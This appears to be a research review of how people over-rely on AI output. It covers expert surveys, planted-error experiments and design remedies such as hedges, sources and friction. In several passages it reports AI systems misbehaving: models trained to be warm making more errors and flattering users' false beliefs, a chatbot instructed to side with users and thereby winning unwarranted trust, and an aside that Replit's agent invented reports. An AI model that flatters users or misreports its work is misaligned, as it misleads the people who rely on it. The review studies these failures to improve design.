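The test does not measure how often people encounter errors in everyday use. For the current version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. People who ask about common subjects will presumably see fewer errors than these figures suggest.

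### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI over the next five years, including overreliance. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings.

Overreliance was not among the five risks the experts considered most severe, which included weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. But they put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 5% for all 24 risks, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

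These figures are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. An average can also hide disagreement. If 90 experts put a risk at 0.5% and ten put it at 50%, the average is just over 5%, a figure none of them believes. Because the ratings emphasize severe harm, they are also a poor guide to everyday mistakes. Overreliance could mislead millions of people in small ways without coming near the study's threshold for catastrophe.

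Saeri, Graham and colleagues say they relied on expert judgement in a companion study, *Unmitigated?* (2026), partly because many AI risks have not yet materialised and therefore have no base rates. Overreliance has materialised, but it still has no base rate because nobody has collected the data.

### The data a real rate would need

Calculating the rate of misplaced trust in a product would require four numbers from the same period: how often people used it, how often it gave them incorrect output, how often they accepted that output, and how often doing so led to harm.

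Companies know how often people use their products, and they can estimate how often the responses contain errors by checking a sample. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives such estimates for several models that are now out of date. 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's contained at least one major factual error.

Measuring how many errors users accept is harder, because a chat log ends before the user does anything with the answer. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting dangerous commands in its test of permission prompts, and Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend studies with planted errors. For written work, they suggest comparing the model's text with the user's final version to see how much the user kept.

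Measuring misplaced trust requires both the number of errors shown to users and the share that users accept, because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose users accepted half of the flawed responses from GPT-4o but 80% of those from gpt-5-thinking, because errors had become too rare to be worth looking for. The overreliance rate would have risen from 50% to 80%, but in every 1,000 responses, users would have accepted about 38 flawed ones instead of 103. A company could truthfully publish either result and leave out the other.

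Harm is the hardest to count. According to an article by the AI Incident Database, many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports, which could serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, though fear of liability may discourage companies from recording harm as such. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that would also take reports from users and victims. But people can only report errors they have noticed. To find the rest, a company would have to contact a random sample of users who had received a wrong answer and ask what they did with it. For advice about health or money, it might have to wait weeks to learn the consequences.

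## Controlled experiments: which design features raise reliance on wrong output

In an experiment, researchers choose which answers are wrong and record who accepts them. They can also give two groups the same wrong answer in different forms to test whether a longer explanation, a link or a friendly tone makes people more likely to believe it. Researchers can rarely separate the effects of such features using lawsuits and crash reports.

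### Planted errors and the switch fraction

In a typical experiment, participants answer a question, see advice they believe comes from an AI system, and then give a final answer. The researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong and randomly vary one feature of it. Some studies skip the first answer and record only whether the final answer agrees with the advice.

When there is a first answer, researchers can calculate the switch fraction:

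- Switch fraction = first answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice.

The denominator leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the AI, because the advice may have made no difference to them. But a single overall fraction can hide how often people switch to wrong answers. Suppose two groups answer yes-or-no questions and each disagrees with the AI 40 times, and the AI is right in 30 of those disagreements. Careful users switch in 24 of the 30 cases where the AI is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong. Indiscriminate users switch in 21 and 7. Both groups switch 70% of the time (28 out of 40), but the careful users gain a net 20 correct answers and the indiscriminate users gain 14. The fraction is most useful when researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice.

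*Adjust for Trust* (2025) used this measure to test whether trust predicts reliance. Participants rated their trust after each decision, and the researchers compared each rating with the participant's next decision. Higher trust went with more overreliance (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and lower trust with more underreliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations were calculated from averages for each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions.

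### Two older experiments: an evacuation robot and false AI ratings

In 2016, Robinette and colleagues had 26 people follow a guide robot inside a building, and half of them saw it navigate badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had guided badly.

The researchers thought people saw the robot as an authority, especially under stress. They had found that people trusted a faulty robot less in simulations without an emergency, according to CBS News. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered whether participants had sensed they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or assumed they had to follow to complete the experiment. In further tests, people stopped following the robot only when it made errors during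 the emergency itself, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The sample was also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about 5% of the time. The result shows that seeing a recent failure may not stop people from following a robot, but it doesn't establish how often they would refuse.

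Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience. The table shows them alongside results from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI.

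| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | The same scans, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but the most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

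The mammogram figures overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice, which improves accuracy, rather than with no advice. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of these images correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their score by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. The aneurysm study avoids this problem because the same people also read the same scans without AI. But each group contributed only 30 readings of the scans with false findings, so chance may partly explain why the very experienced readers appeared unaffected.

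### Longer answers and detailed reasons

A language model's text can make an answer seem more certain than the model's own calculations suggest. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between this confidence and that of 301 participants, who read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct.

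Such estimates can be bad in two ways. Calibration error is the gap between how confident people are and how often the answer is right. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap within each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If people are 90% confident in 60 answers of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in 40 answers of which 45% are right, the error is 20 percentage points (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5). Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer from a 60% accurate model a 60% chance of being right has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues scored discrimination with the same measure the Michigan researchers used for Epic's sepsis model, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

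Participants did badly on both measures. On discrimination, the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This overestimate depends on the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

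In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. Participants were, sensibly, less confident in answers that expressed doubt.

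Believing the model too much did not always make participants less accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. By Fok and Weld's standard, which judges the strategy rather than the result, most of these people would have done well to follow the model, because their own answers were even less reliable.

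In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people used answers from an invented AI system called Theta. They gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no or two-option questions each, along with Theta's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

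| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' score, if AI is right 50% of the time | Score if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(The last column is a calculation that assumes people would behave in the same way with a more accurate system.)

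Explanations of why an answer was supposedly correct made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. The AI products could write a plausible explanation for either a right or a wrong answer, so the explanation was weak evidence that the answer was right.

Participants did not give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the high rates of agreement with wrong answers include people who would have made the same mistake alone. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. If those people were typical, a bare wrong answer accounted for at most 28 of the 78.2 percentage points.

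Two other studies suggest that choosing a better style of explanation may not solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The subject made more difference, and the match was better on census data than on data about students. In a fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people without help had little confidence in their judgements. Those who got help reported an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong, and retrieved documents made them more confident than explanations did.

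### Links and contradictions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to sources to answers without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points. Whether a company should remove explanations depends on how accurate its system is. By the figures in the table, people score best with sources alone when the AI is right half the time, but they do better with both sources and an explanation once it is right more than about 57% of the time. The calculation counts all errors equally, so the threshold would be higher where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

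Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so. Although the links were real and the pages mostly accurate, 63% of those who clicked still got the question wrong. A fabricated citation gives readers no real source to check, and several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

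Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the high agreement with self-contradictory answers suggests that many people were not reading closely. Schwartz missed a similar clue in the *Varghese* decision, which changed plaintiffs partway through.

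### Friendly models and flattering advice

Companies train chatbots to sound warm, which can make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies in a more empathetic, informal style and trained five models on them. The retrained models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

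The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. To check that retraining itself had not caused the gap, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

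No users took part in that experiment, so it shows that warmth can produce more wrong output, but not whether people accept it more readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how users respond in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or did not, in a warm or a neutral style. Replies that took their side made them feel much more in the right, but the warm style had no significant effect on that judgement.

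Together, the two papers suggest that training a model to be friendly does more harm by worsening what it says than the friendly tone does by making a given mistake more persuasive. This conclusion is tentative because participants read only one short reply, while Winters and Brooks talked with ChatGPT for weeks.

The most realistic of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives in eight exchanges with a chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the instructions. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The results compare the agreeing chatbot with the disapproving one:

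| Measure | Difference with the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in its integrity | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

People thus had more trust in the chatbot that gave them less reason to reconsider, and often described it as objective or fair. A company that trains on user ratings would reward this behaviour, as OpenAI did before it withdrew its GPT-4o update. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from it, and a low trust rating does not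 mean that the advice had no effect.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the 25% difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people feel worse about themselves, rather than the agreeing one making them feel better. Nobody could say who was right in the real conflicts, so accepting the flattering advice was not necessarily a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence of mistakes, though they rely on an online forum's verdict about who was right.

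### How people lose trust after an error

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested whether people drop a system once it has failed them, in which case overreliance should correct itself. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and immediately learned the result.

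In the control group, the AI's stated confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy throughout. A second group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more answers for which the confidence was again a fair guide. The control group bet about seven cents on average, and the second group bet about five. The confident errors also made people worse at judging the AI, with 78% of their bets correct compared with 89% in the control group. After the errors, the second group earned 4.0 cents a question while the control group earned 5.2, and the second group's bets stayed lower even after a long run of reliable answers. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets.

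An AI that understated its confidence in five correct answers damaged trust less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents a question. A few confident errors can make people who relied too much on an AI lose trust in it and start rejecting good advice.

The timing and seriousness of an error also matter. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had labelled as safe or dangerous. Most participants saw one false alarm, either minor or serious, at the start, at the end or at a random point, and the rest saw none. Half of the scenarios were about military security and half were about protecting children on social media.

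Trust was lowest after a serious error on the last image, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after a minor error in the same place. In the military scenario, a serious final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. The researchers found no significant differences in the social media scenario. Participants rated their trust right after the last image, so trust could recover over 13 correct labels after an early error but had no chance to recover after a late one. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging results so that a session ends well. The study measured only self-reported trust, not whether participants would have accepted the next label.

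These findings seem to conflict with the evacuation study, in which people followed a robot after watching it fail. Stress may explain part of the difference. It may also matter that the robot had failed at a different task from the evacuation, whereas the betting game repeated the same task and showed the result each time. Like the people who followed the robot, Lemkin kept using Replit's agent after he caught it inventing reports.

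Users also have to notice an error before it can reduce their trust. Nobody told Schwartz or Moffatt about the errors in their cases until they had acted on them, and a driver may get no warning before the first serious failure.

### The Oxford trial: good answers that did not reach the user

Some failures that look like too much trust have a different cause. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally choose, such as a search engine.

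| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. A company that had tested only the models would have expected these users to name a relevant condition almost every time.

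In the transcripts, many people left out symptoms that were in the scenario because they did not know which ones mattered, and the chatbots often did not ask about them. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. People then had to pick it out from several suggestions, some of them wrong, and often left it out of their final answer.

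Those steps account for most of the 60-point gap on conditions. Roughly 20 to 30 points of it arose before the chatbot had named a relevant condition, mainly through poor communication. Most of the rest arose afterwards, when people did not use a correct suggestion. That second part is closer to underreliance than to overreliance. Making these users more sceptical would not have supplied the missing symptoms, and might have led them to reject more of the correct suggestions.

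Users could still trust the chatbot too much in the same conversations. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Following the first answer would have been dangerous, but the person who received it had no way to know that slightly different wording would have produced the opposite advice. The better remedy, as in the bromide case, is therefore a chatbot that asks more questions.

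The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results did not predict where people would fail, so simulations are a poor substitute for testing a health chatbot on the public.

### How laboratory conditions affect the results

The experiments support several explanations drawn from the real cases. Detail makes wrong answers more believable, as the judges' names and docket numbers did for Schwartz. People trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, as Brooks did. Many users do not open the sources, which fits with Moffatt not clicking the airline's link.

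People probably check sources more in a laboratory than they do at home. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and those participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. In their online experiment, where nobody was watching, participants did so 25.8% of the time. Pew found that Americans clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the rates fall in the order one would expect if being observed makes people more careful.

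Low stakes may have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 whether or not their answers were correct, so participants lost no money by accepting a wrong fact about Brazil. A person with chest pain has far more reason to check, but may also be frightened, and fear seems to have made people more willing to follow the evacuation robot. The experiments may therefore either overstate or understate overreliance where serious harm is possible.

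Short sessions are a clearer limitation. Most of these online experiments lasted between seven and 20 minutes, while Brooks spent about 300 hours on his conversation. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, users refused dangerous commands much less often after 50 prompts than at the start, a change that an eight-question experiment could not detect. Participants also had no history with Theta, so they had not built up trust from months of good answers or learned its particular weaknesses.

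The models are also old. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and the Oxford trial used models from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions and may ask better questions themselves, so the error rates and the size of the Oxford gap are probably out of date. The effect of long explanations on readers who cannot judge them is more likely to remain, because it depends on the reader as much as on the model.

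Better models also make overreliance harder to study. If an AI is wrong on 2% of questions, an experiment with eight questions has an 85% chance of containing no errors. Researchers therefore plant far more errors than a good product makes; half of Theta's answers were wrong. People watching for road hazards miss many more when hazards are rare, and the same may well be true of people reading a chatbot's answers. If so, agreement with the occasional wrong answer from a good model could be higher than the 83% found when Theta gave an explanation.

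## Tests of design remedies and the lessons for designers

Researchers have tested five main ways to make people rely on AI systems more carefully: general disclaimers, statements of uncertainty, explanations, evidence displayed beside the answer, and friction (an added step, delay or question before the user accepts output). General disclaimers that AI can be wrong do little. Designs that help users check a specific answer, or make them pause at a specific decision, have worked better, though each has drawbacks.

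### General disclaimers

A standing warning is a cheap safeguard for a company to add. Kıyak and colleagues tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The students read three cases that could each fit two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each. They then received feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. A randomly selected group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The warning did not significantly change how often students took the advice.

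In the trial, the warning did not make ChatGPT less persuasive. But both diagnoses were plausible, so the advice was never clearly wrong, and the trial could not show whether a warning helps anyone catch an error. A warning may not help, because if five answers in 100 are wrong and all 100 carry the same warning, a user who takes it seriously still doesn't know which five to check.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI output and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the false claims they read. More targeted information looked promising. In another study, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of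 task.

Disclaimers sometimes change behaviour. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one on law school admission questions and on numerical estimates. For the estimates, they measured the weight of advice, or how far people move from their own first figure towards the AI's. Someone who starts at 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. With the disclaimer, fewer people moved all the way to the AI's figure. The researchers warn that a result on one task may not carry over to another.

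Some users take a disclaimer as a reason to trust the system. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice, and one participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The survey is too small to show how common this reaction is, and its ratings are hard to interpret because participants scored the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.26 when it appeared in a banner at the top.

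More thorough training does not always prevent overtrust either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions. The course did not fully protect them, though it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

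### Statements of uncertainty

A hedge on a single answer can be more useful than a general disclaimer, provided that the AI hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. People certainly respond to the wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question, instead of looking it up, depending on how the answer began:

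| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

The 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" shows that small changes in wording matter a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that readers take a statement without a hedge as a confident one.

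One experiment in the review by Blanchard and colleagues tested hedging in answers to medical questions. In 2023, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI that was right on four of the eight.

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
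| AI answers, half beginning with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half beginning with a phrase like "It's unclear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, while impersonal ones made no significant difference. Even so, people with hedged answers did no better than those without the AI, who nearly always searched the internet themselves.

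The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants gained because they relied less on an AI that was wrong half the time. Random hedges on an AI that is right 95% of the time would probably do harm, because most of the answers people rejected would be correct. A company therefore has to make the model's hedges match its accuracy, and ordinary training can work against that. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which the people who rate answers for training often preferred confident ones, whether or not they were correct.

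Designers can also mark the doubtful words within an answer. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) described such marks as an "attention guide" that helped them decide what to check. Others complained that they did not understand where the uncertainty values came from. Many participants checked the answers even when they saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because the questions were medical and the interface made its search tools prominent.

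### Why explanations can raise trust without improving decisions

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

- chance that the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking.

If 5% of answers are wrong and each wrong answer wastes an hour, checking an answer saves three minutes on average. So checking is worthwhile if it takes a one-minute look at the right page, but not if it takes a ten-minute search.

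An explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check, for example by quoting the sentence that settles the question and showing the page it came from. A paragraph of arguments for the answer makes an error seem less likely, so the user sees less reason to check, but checking is no easier. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar contrast between sources, which make checking easier, and explanations, which can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

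In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that added no information raised trust as much as informative ones did. They call features that raise trust without any real connection to the model or its data "trust junk".

Explanations do not always improve decisions, even when they are correct. Solan's *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to make their decisions more accurate. They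 recommend explanations that prompt users to check for themselves.

### Evidence displayed beside the answer

People seldom click on links to sources, so Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer (*Show me the evidence*, 2026). They asked 208 people to assess eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

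Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, an invented AI system, people who had links to sources agreed with 68.2% of its wrong answers.

Displaying the documents probably explains only part of that difference. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because participants could choose to do more research without penalty and without having to find the right answer. The experiment had no group without documents, so it could not measure how much the documents contributed.

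The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they did reduce reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. These explanations did better than Theta's, perhaps because they quoted the documents and readers could compare the two. One participant mentioned spotting "errors in the AI's logic" this way.

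Displayed evidence can also mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants could not tell where the statistics came from, but some still treated documents that contained them as more credible.

### Friction

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an influential early test of friction, with 199 people in the final analysis. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, choose their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The three forms of friction did about equally well, so the table combines them.

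| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction more than tripled the share of correct choices on the meals the AI got wrong, but people who never saw the AI did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because friction also made people reject some good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to about 67%.

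The researchers also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who do not. The share who followed the AI's wrong choice fell from 77% to 57% in the first group and from 50% to 37% in the second, though the second drop could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that friction mostly helps people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between the groups. The evidence for this is modest, because both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

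### An adaptive method: matching the remedy to the user's trust

A remedy that makes trusting users more careful may lead distrustful users to reject even more good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason therefore chose the remedy according to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. They tested the method on laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. Each participant worked through 30 problems in the same way:

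1. The participant answered without help.
2. The AI gave its answer and stated its confidence, and the participant made a final choice.
3. The participant learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The method uses the participant's latest trust rating, rather than an estimate of trust from behaviour, to decide what to show with the AI's next answer. After a rating below 5, the AI added a supporting explanation of why its answer was right. After a rating above 8, it kept its answer but added a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For example, the AI might diagnose laryngitis but point out that pain around the tonsil could suggest a different infection. After a rating from 5 to 8, participants saw only the answer and the confidence figure.

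Supporting explanations and counter-explanations address different mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. A supporting explanation gives a distrustful user a reason to reconsider good advice, and the user's existing doubts offer some protection if the advice is bad. A counter-explanation raises doubts that a trusting user is unlikely to raise alone.

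The researchers report up to 38% less inappropriate reliance (the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates) and up to 20% better accuracy. These two figures come from different remedies:

| Remedy | User's trust | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Below 5 | 9–38% lower | 10–19% higher |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | 19–36% lower | 8–20% higher |

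Both rows cover only problems on which the participant first disagreed with the AI, so the method would improve a full day's decisions by less. The groups were also small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each condition.

The timing of explanations mattered as well as their content. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every answer became less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, trusting participants who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who saw none.

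Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses on the science questions. When trust was above 8, participants saw the AI's answer and then had to wait ten seconds before making their final choice. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, a message that the AI was thinking delayed its answer by ten seconds, which did not help. A wait before the advice did help in the meal experiment, where participants had not yet answered and could use the time to form their own view. A pause probably works only if people have something to think about during it.

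The method also worked with a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1, on the science questions. The model generated ten lines of reasoning for each question, and the most common answer became its advice. Users could be shown a line that supported this answer as the supporting explanation, or one that reached the other answer as the counter-explanation. When trust was very low or very high, accuracy was 67.8% with the method and 58.4% without it. At high trust, overreliance was 42.4% with the method and 56.4% without it.

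The main obstacle to using this remedy in a product is finding out how much the user trusts the AI. None of the five methods tested for predicting trust from earlier interactions, such as using the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, reliably detected high or low trust. A product could ask its users, but few people would want to rate their trust after every answer. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, which lawyers and patients rarely do. High trust is not always a mistake, and if the AI is much more accurate than the user, a counter-explanation may do more harm than good.

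The fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues helps show where the adaptive method could be useful. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents, although both correlations were weak. Evidence that users have to open themselves may therefore be least helpful to trusting users, who need it most. A product could open the most relevant document automatically for a trusting user, but neither study tested this. The adaptive results also suggest why explanations made no overall difference in the fact-checking study. They may have helped distrustful participants and misled trusting ones, so that the two effects cancelled out in the average.

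### What the remedies cost

Friction takes time: a ten-second pause on each of 60 answers a day adds up to ten minutes, but pausing on one in 20 of those answers takes only 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest friction only where it is likely to improve the decision. A product would need to predict those cases, perhaps from the model's confidence or the harm a mistake could do.

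Friction may also stop working when it is repeated, as it seemed to in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the adaptive one 15 to 20, so neither can show whether a pause still makes people think after a month.

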